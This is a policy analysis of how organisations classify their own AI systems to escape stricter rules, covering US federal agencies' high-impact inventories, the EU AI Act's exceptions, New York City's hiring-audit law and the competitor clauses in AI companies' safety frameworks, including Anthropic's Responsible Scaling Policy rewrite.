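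An agency can also claim no exception and leave the safeguards unreported. For each of the eight safeguards that the register tracks, agencies gave no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported an established appeal process for 16 uses. Many of these blanks are legitimate because OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses, and a blank doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. But Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. M-25-21 gives the public no rights against an agency, so an agency that leaves a field blank risks little beyond a question from OMB and has little reason to request and publish a waiver.

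More than half of the uses in the inventory were in pre-deployment (1,479) or in a pilot (440). New projects normally begin in one of these stages, so the figure is not a sign of exemption shopping. Projects that stayed in a pilot for several years would be a sign of it.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Several agencies changed their entries as the deadline arrived. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a file dated 7 April, four days after the deadline.

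The timing is weak evidence that the agencies relabelled systems to avoid the requirements. A deadline also prompts agencies to correct old mistakes, and OMB had told them to update their inventories for this one. What the systems do is better evidence. Copilot is a general office assistant, and OMB lists drafting documents, summarising reports and transcribing meetings among the everyday uses that agencies may report collectively unless they are high-impact. Oak Ridge's first label may well have been a mistake. However, staff can use a general assistant for almost anything, including a decision about a person, and Energy did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. EPA kept the high-impact label on another deployed system that had not yet met all the requirements. An agency trying to avoid them would have been tempted to relabel that system too.

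The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did most of what the rules required. It filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which made them exempt. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a system that falls short, so moving one back to pre-deployment would be an abuse only if staff kept using it, and there is no report that they did.

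Results at other agencies were mixed. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

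At the time of FedScoop's article, the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had not published updates. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. Justice and Homeland Security together hold 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the known reclassifications leave out two of the largest users of high-impact AI. Either department may have reclassified more systems than Energy did, or none.

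### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21 treats AI used in a sensitive decision as high-impact only if its output serves as "a principal basis" for the decision, with or without human oversight. The wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so relying on an official's judgement as well shouldn't be enough to exclude the AI from the high-impact category.

Many agencies have read the phrase more narrowly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies often conclude that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the phrase might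 confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to establish.

The definitions in M-24-10 already depended on the phrase before 2025, although Brookings describes the 2024 inventory as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a broader test. The larger change in 2025 was in who could apply the test.

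The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave the most detailed reading of "principal basis" in August 2026. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises agencies that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Human oversight alone does not exempt the system. The official's review must itself justify the decision, so that the decision could stand without the AI.

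The memo applies this reading to uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. An agency may let AI screen résumés, or score and rank candidates, and still conclude that the use is not high-impact. To reach that conclusion for screening, the deciding official must consider the applicant's whole file and be able to reach the same result from the original documents. For scoring, each score must also be traceable to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If the official merely approves the AI's output, or gives written reasons that repeat the AI's, the output is a principal basis for the decision and the agency must apply the minimum practices. OPM wrote the memo in consultation with OMB, but each agency makes its own determination.

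Following the terms of this exception to the letter can take a lot of staff time. Suppose that 600 people apply for a job (the figures are invented). An official who spends ten minutes on each file needs 100 hours, so the AI saves little screening work. Glancing at the AI's summary for a minute per file takes only ten hours, but the official no longer meets the conditions. The exception therefore saves time mainly for agencies that don't do the review they have promised. The memo makes it easier to claim by supplying model wording for the determination, with a box to tick for each result. An inspector could test the claims by sampling files and checking how often the official's reasons merely restate the AI's.

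Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Staff who try something new risk being accused of misuse, while others get the benefits of faster hiring. If that is right, many agencies were doing the opposite of exemption shopping. But Starr describes people who "freeze", so some of them probably avoided AI instead of adopting it with full safeguards. OPM also wants to speed up hiring, which took 87 days on average against a target of 80, so it has its own reason to describe the existing practice as too strict.

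Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but was most struck by the advice on evaluating applicants. An AI recommendation about a candidate is likely to affect the decision substantially, but an agency that follows the memo need not apply the minimum practices to such recommendations. The agency still has other duties, including those on veterans' preference, privacy and access for disabled applicants.

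### Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services

VA and Health and Human Services (HHS), which both deal with health, have labelled their systems very differently. In 2025 VA marked 215 of its 367 uses (59%) as high-impact, and HHS marked 2 of its 447 (0.4%). The gap is older than M-25-21, so M-25-21's easier determination can't have caused it. In the January 2025 count, VA had marked 145 of 229 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, and HHS had marked 4 of 271.

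Their missions explain part of the difference. VA runs hospitals and treats patients, while much of HHS's work is research, regulation and grants. Brookings counts 166 health and medical uses at VA and 89 at HHS. Even so, at least 87 of the HHS uses have no high-impact label. Some may only support research or paperwork, but HHS also runs Medicare, and M-25-21's presumption covers the allocation of care under public insurance.

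VA may also apply the label broadly. According to GovExec, its high-impact uses include a voice bot for call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data. VA could easily have described either one as assistance to staff, but it accepted the strict category and the extra work this requires once a system is in use. The difference between the departments could come from caution at VA, leniency at HHS or lawyers interpreting the rules differently. To distinguish these explanations, independent reviewers would have to classify a sample of systems from both departments by the same standard.

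### An inspector general's second opinion

In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) examined a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans and concluded that it met the definition of high-impact AI. Managers had told the inspector general's staff that it did not, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The text of M-25-21 supports the inspector general's reading, because the uses it presumes to be high-impact include both loans and the detection of fraudulent use of government services.

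Another exception seems to fit the SBA's project better. The agency could have asked its Chief AI Officer to certify it as a limited pilot, which would have put it on the agency's central record and required minimum practices where practicable. This resembles the hospital's choice in the opening example. However, the inspector general also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had never convened its AI governance board. Without such a process, managers may not have known that they had a choice of exceptions, let alone compared them. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop such a process. Its inventory had omitted the pilot, so the system is in neither the 445 nor the 110.

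## Self-classification under the EU AI Act and New York City's hiring law

Managers at the SBA decided which category their fraud detector belonged to, and an inspector general later disagreed. Under the EU AI Act, private companies will make the same kind of decision about products they sell. The main high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The only evidence from the EU is therefore the Act's text and some forecasts, with no record of how companies classify their products in practice. New York City does have a record, because it has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023 and leaves each employer to decide whether the law covers the software it uses.

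### How a provider can classify its own system

Annex III lists broad uses, so it catches some harmless software along with the risky kind. Article 6(3) is the rule that lets a provider take such software out of the high-risk category. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions:

- It is intended to perform a narrow procedural task.
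- It is intended to improve the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It is intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and not to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It is intended to do preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The same article describes a harmless system as one that does not materially influence a decision. The provider of a system like the hospital's in the opening example could therefore rely on the fourth condition, but an authority could answer that the system does influence the decision.

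Each condition depends on what the provider intends, and the provider supplies most of the evidence of that intent. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. The sales material is a useful check, because a company that advertises a tool for finding the best candidates will struggle to persuade an authority that the tool only prepares files.

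The bar on self-classifying systems that profile people excludes many of the systems for which self-classification would save the most trouble. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability.

The European Commission may add or reword a condition for exemption if concrete and reliable evidence shows that Annex III covers harmless systems, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deleting it is necessary to protect people. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

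A provider that uses Article 6(3) keeps a written assessment on file, and an authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system. Under Article 80 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider whose system turns out to be high-risk must bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. Unless the authority can prove that purpose, a provider that chose a wrong but arguable classification may face no consequence beyond having to comply late, which is the same weakness Bown found in trade law.

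Some companies also face lower maximum fines. The 2024 text caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the cap is whichever is lower. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendment, reports that the lower cap now also applies to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, this cuts the maximum from €15 million to €3 million.

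In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems they had classified as not high-risk. The final amendment kept the requirement but shortened the entry. Outsiders should therefore be able to count the systems classified this way. To judge whether a classification is right, they would also need to know which condition the provider relied on and why.

### The Act's other exceptions

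The grace period for systems already on the market lets a provider avoid the high-risk duties without classifying anything, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty about when they must comply, but they also let a company that hopes to avoid complying know exactly when it must launch. The protection is weaker for systems intended for public authorities, which under the 2024 text must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

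The AI Act's exclusions for research and defence are narrower than their names suggest. The research exclusion covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A separate exclusion covers testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. The defence exclusion applies only to the extent that a system serves an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose. If a company sells the same software to an army and a supermarket chain, the Act still applies to the supermarket's version. Publishing a high-risk system as open source doesn't exempt it either.

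The emergency derogation in Article 46 (2024 text) is stricter than the FDA's "may be effective" standard for medical products. A national authority can admit an AI system early only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the provider must still do all the safety work but doesn't have to wait for the formal assessment. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act has a similar rule for live facial recognition by police in public places, under which police must ask for permission within 24 hours.

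Under the 2026 amendment, AI inside a product no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a program that shortens waiting times for a lift would not count, unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where it will limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal or better protection.

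According to Cuatrecasas, most of the Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines, and the Commission must write the equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Parliament had wanted to treat every kind of regulated product this way. This exception depends on what manufacturers make, so they don't choose it. But if the machinery requirements turn out lighter, makers of borderline products will have a reason to care whether those products legally count as machines.

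General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, fall under different rules, which have applied since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category unless the Commission agrees. The provider of a hiring tool, by contrast, can decide for itself whether the tool qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3), although authorities can later ask for its file.

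### One hiring tool compared across the exceptions

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and scores each applicant's suitability from 1 to 100. Employers interview the people with the highest scores. Annex III covers recruitment, so the tool starts out as high-risk.

| Route | Does it fit the scoring tool? | Who decides | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | No, because scoring people's suitability for work is profiling | The provider | Write an assessment, register the system, hand over the file on request |
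| Grace period | Yes, if the tool is lawfully on sale before 2 December 2027 | Nobody | Avoid significant design changes |
| Research exclusion | Only if the tool serves research alone | The provider | Keep it out of real hiring |
| Defence exclusion | Only for use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The provider | Treat every civilian customer under the full rules |
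| Emergency derogation | Almost never | A national authority | Show an exceptional public reason and meet the substantive requirements |
| Full compliance | Yes | The provider, through an internal check | Manage risks, check data, document the system, provide for human oversight, register |

The grace period is the least burdensome option that fits. A company that already sells the tool can rely on it without gaming the rules. Its claim is more doubtful if it rushes out an unfinished version in November 2027 to beat the cutoff. To keep the grace period, the company must also avoid significant updates, which is hard because hiring software changes often and a competitor's newer product may win customers. I expect most disputes to be about whether an update was "significant".

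Self-classification is the tempting option. The company could use the exception honestly by removing the score and having the software only copy diplomas and dates into a standard form, which would be a narrow procedural task. It could also keep the score, call it preparatory and point out that a recruiter always reads the application. An authority that examined the system would reject that argument because of the bar on profiling, so the claim is worth making only if the company expects that nobody will check.

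Even a provider that complies fully doesn't need an outside examiner, because the 2024 text lets providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A false classification mostly saves the company work, but some of that work, such as checking the data for bias, protects applicants.

### How a New York employer decides that the law doesn't apply

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers that use automated employment decision tools, not the companies that make them. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex before using it and every year afterward. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

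The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has defined that phrase to cover three uses of a tool's output. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists them: relying on the output alone, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, and using it to overrule a different conclusion.

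Small changes in weighting can decide whether New York City's law applies. An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a rating of past experience. If the score counts for 34% and the others for 33% each, the law covers the tool. Shifting one percentage point from the score to the interview takes the tool outside the law, provided that the score never overrules the other two, even though the software and its biases are the same. Few employers write down exact weights, which makes the boundary harder for an outsider to check.

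Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says employers who keep human managers in the predominant role can properly say that the city's law doesn't cover them. It also calls this a loophole, which bills in the state legislature aimed to close. An employer that actually gives its managers the main say is using the limit as the city wrote it, and may be protecting applicants from a bad score. The claim is doubtful when managers officially have the main say but follow the score in practice. OPM's reading of "principal basis" leaves the same gap in US federal hiring.

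Unlike a European provider, the New York employer does not have to write an assessment or make an entry in a register. The argument that human judgment outweighs the tool's output would also fail in the EU for a tool that scores applicants, because systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, however much attention a recruiter pays to the score.

### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that 18 employers (5%) had posted bias audits and 13 (3%) had posted notices about their tools. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. Most of the employers sampled had hired recent Cornell graduates, so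 the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

These low figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or emailed the notice to applicants, where the students could not see it because they didn't apply. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that complied, but they could not calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covered.

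The researchers also wrote to employers to ask what their study had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is the closest thing to a count of employers claiming the exception, but it is weak evidence because the researchers could not inspect the employers' software, and some of the 23 may not use AI in hiring. Another employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it said its tool fell outside the law.

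The results in the published audits are more suggestive. Auditors report an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

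Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad audit result doesn't violate it. But publishing the result can give evidence to rejected applicants or to the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. An employer can wait for the audit, see the ratios and only then decide whether it thinks the law covers its tool. If the tool's role is open to argument, that would be exemption shopping with unusually good information about the consequences of complying. An employer that knows the law applies and doesn't publish its audit is breaking the law. The researchers say their data are consistent with selective publication but can't prove it. They found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but it may have done so because it no longer used the tool.

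The students did their search only a few months after the law took effect, when employers and auditors were still learning how it worked. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. Most large companies had evidently still not published an audit, though some may not hire in New York or use a tool the law covers.

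### The state comptroller's audit and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. Other complaints may not have reached the department, since DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never did.

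Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, even when the complaint line works. Applicants normally learn about a tool from the employer's notice. An employer that has decided the law doesn't apply sends no notice, so the applicants with the most reason to complain are the least likely to know it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 came from lists of companies that had published bias audits. Even a perfect review of that group would have missed an employer that published nothing because it had wrongly decided that the law did not cover it. In terms of the cost model, the city was checking employers that took the strict route but not those that used the exception.

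The department also had trouble judging whether a tool fell under the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had little in-house technical expertise and did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help.

An employer that expected this level of enforcement risked little by making a wrong classification. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500. If the employer put its chance of that fine at a hypothetical 1%, the expected cost would be $5,475 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the maximum could be higher.

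The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It agreed to review published audits more thoroughly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. If the department keeps to that answer, employers that publish audits will face closer scrutiny, while those that publish nothing will face about the same amount as before. That would give an employer with a borderline tool one more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

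*Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it.

The city has since begun putting more effort into enforcement in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints and recommend cases. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Cunningham and Witt told employers in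 August not to assume that quiet enforcement means low risk.

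## Exceptions written into AI companies' safety frameworks

An AI company both writes and applies its own safety framework, and can include whatever exceptions it likes. A New York employer, by contrast, decides whether the city's hiring law covers its software but did not write that law. Some governments now impose duties of their own, which Anthropic handles in separate compliance documents, but companies still write the frameworks, and the exact wording shows how much freedom each company has kept.

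Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record among these frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated history of it online. The company has published nine versions since September 2023. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026.

### How Anthropic's competitor clause grew

The 2023 version of Anthropic's framework let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of an emergency, in which a clearly bad actor develops AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops that actor. AI also had to be useful for stopping the actor. The exception resembles a plea of self-defence, because Anthropic would relax its rules to fight a particular danger.

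The second version, of October 2024, broadened the clause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the clause applies if another developer has passed a capability threshold or is about to, lacks safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and is acting in ways that pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it does so, it promises to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

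The clause no longer required the rival to be a bad actor, so a well-meaning company whose security lagged behind its models could trigger it if the danger was serious enough. It also no longer required that lowering the safeguards help stop anyone.

The clause was also written on the assumption that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small, so the company did not have to demonstrate this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival gives a million people unguarded access to a dangerous model and Anthropic has two million users. If Anthropic removed its safeguards, three times as many people would have unguarded access, yet all three conditions would be met. Anthropic could reply that a determined attacker would already have gone to the rival, which may be true, but the clause did not require the company to show it.

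The clause also set no minimum level of safeguards. Anthropic could have lowered them to the rival's level or below, and had no duty to restore them if the rival improved.

The clause was in footnote 17, on page 13, attached to a sentence about changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to propose any change. The board then had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic would probably have had to follow the same procedure to use the clause, but the footnote does not specify who would decide.

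### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

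OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was only about to reach a threshold. OpenAI must also show that lowering its safeguards adds little risk, which Anthropic assumed. In the example above, OpenAI would have to explain why tripling the number of people with unguarded access did not matter.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this means the most careless competitor sets the minimum. If a rival releases a model with no safeguards, a single weak filter would meet the requirement. Only the finding about overall risk would then restrain OpenAI, and OpenAI makes that finding itself. The public statement is the only condition an outsider can easily check.

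Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it does not require any particular rival to do something dangerous. Slow adoption across the industry might be enough for Google DeepMind to hold off on the safeguards itself.

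Meta's 2025 framework built the comparison with rivals into the threshold. Its most serious category, which called for stopping development, covered a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model was not unique. The strict rule would then not apply, and Meta would not need a competitor clause. This exception is harder to notice than OpenAI's because the company never has to announce that it is using it.

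No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one both required some acknowledgement, so proper use would probably have become known, although a company could have broken the terms by quietly lowering its safeguards. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic still said the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, had "not yet arisen". By then it had already rewritten the requirement that the clause would have relaxed.

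### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic opened version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Part of the resulting duty to pause was explicit, though commentators often call it implied. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities and theft of the model by attackers other than the best-resourced states. Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. If it could not make a released model safe enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one.

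Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the pause and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The table compares versions 2.2 and 3.4 for three capabilities, whose definitions also changed somewhat.

| Capability | Version 2.2 required | Version 3.4: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.4: recommended to the industry |
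|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert teams to develop new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Apply ASL-3-level safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument to a higher standard, probably including security against state-level attackers |
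| Roughly doubling the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, to prevent theft by states | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical AI development work, test the model's behaviour and safeguards, publish the findings | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI models themselves |

In November 2026 Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold in the last row, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by states at the equivalent threshold, but under version 3.4 meeting the threshold leads to the research, logging and testing in the third column.

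The two thresholds differ, so the announcement does not prove that Anthropic would have met the old one. Version 2.2 measured growth in effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic put the average at 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant growth of 35 × 35, or about a thousandfold. The July 2026 version measures AI's overall capabilities, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling.

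Version 3 also reversed the competitor clause, which now sets out when Anthropic will do more because of its rivals rather than when it might do less. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

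Suppose that Anthropic is not in the lead and that three competitors have highly capable models. Two of them can make strong safety arguments, but the third can't. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because one requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the other requires every competitor to be safe. Yet this is a situation in which one careless company puts pressure on the rest.

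Uncertainty about rivals now also has the opposite effect on what Anthropic must do. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed grounds for believing that a rival was dangerous before it could lower its safeguards, so the strict requirement remained if it knew little about its rivals. Under version 3.4, it needs strong or clear evidence about its rivals before it has to do more, and it accepts that it will often lack enough information to tell. Williams and Freund describe this change as a shift in the starting point, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

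An argument based on competitors can still justify going ahead. In what it calls a marginal risk analysis, Anthropic may decide that the risk from the whole industry is high but that its own models add little to it. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that compares its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, explains the benefits of continuing and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. This is a more demanding version of the old footnote, but the framework no longer has a firm requirement to pause.

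### The argument over version 3

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite by pointing out that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. This evidence was too weak to persuade governments or other companies to act, and safety regulation moved slowly.

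Some of the higher requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the top level of security it described, meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Weak definitions would also have been harder to notice than an open rewrite of the policy.

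The central argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of all users and only one has strong safeguards. If that company pauses and its customers move to the others, the share of users without strong safeguards rises from 75% to 100%. If its pause instead persuades governments to require strong safeguards from everyone, that share falls to zero. On these invented figures, pausing lowers the expected share if the chance of persuading governments is above 25%.

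However, this example assumes that the careful company's safeguards are good enough, whereas the old duty to pause applied when they were not. A company without good enough safeguards can still argue that it is safer than its rivals, but its case for continuing is weaker because its own model would also be dangerous.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but have mixed views on version 3 overall. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model in breach of the old commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning that could have led others to act. Publishing a report that acknowledges high risk but justifies deployment will not have the same effect. This troubles them less than it troubles some others, partly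 because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

They see the new reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety goals, as real gains in transparency, though Anthropic still sets the goals and judges its own progress. They also worry that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. They think Anthropic could have committed to more without giving up much, for example by setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

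The warning about perverse incentives still partly applies. Like the old competitor clause, the marginal risk analysis gives Anthropic an incentive to understate its own contribution to the risk whenever it would otherwise struggle to justify going ahead. The trust's approval and the published comparison make this harder, but the company still writes the analysis.

Critics of the rewrite complain that Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was. Version 2.2 gives them some support, because the promise was in the first sentence of the summary and the exception was in a footnote near the end. Williams and Freund add that many people seem to have taken the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has acknowledged that moving away from the implied pause was its biggest change. The critics' complaint does not depend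 on whether the new policy is wiser. Outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's next promise if the company can withdraw its central one when keeping it looks too burdensome.

The collective action argument fits awkwardly with a view held by Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices lead others to follow. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. If one company's example has that much influence, dropping a strict commitment could lead others to lower their standards. Both views can hold if a good example spreads practices that require little sacrifice but not those that require a lot, and a long pause requires about as much sacrifice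 as any practice could.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no clause required it to. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

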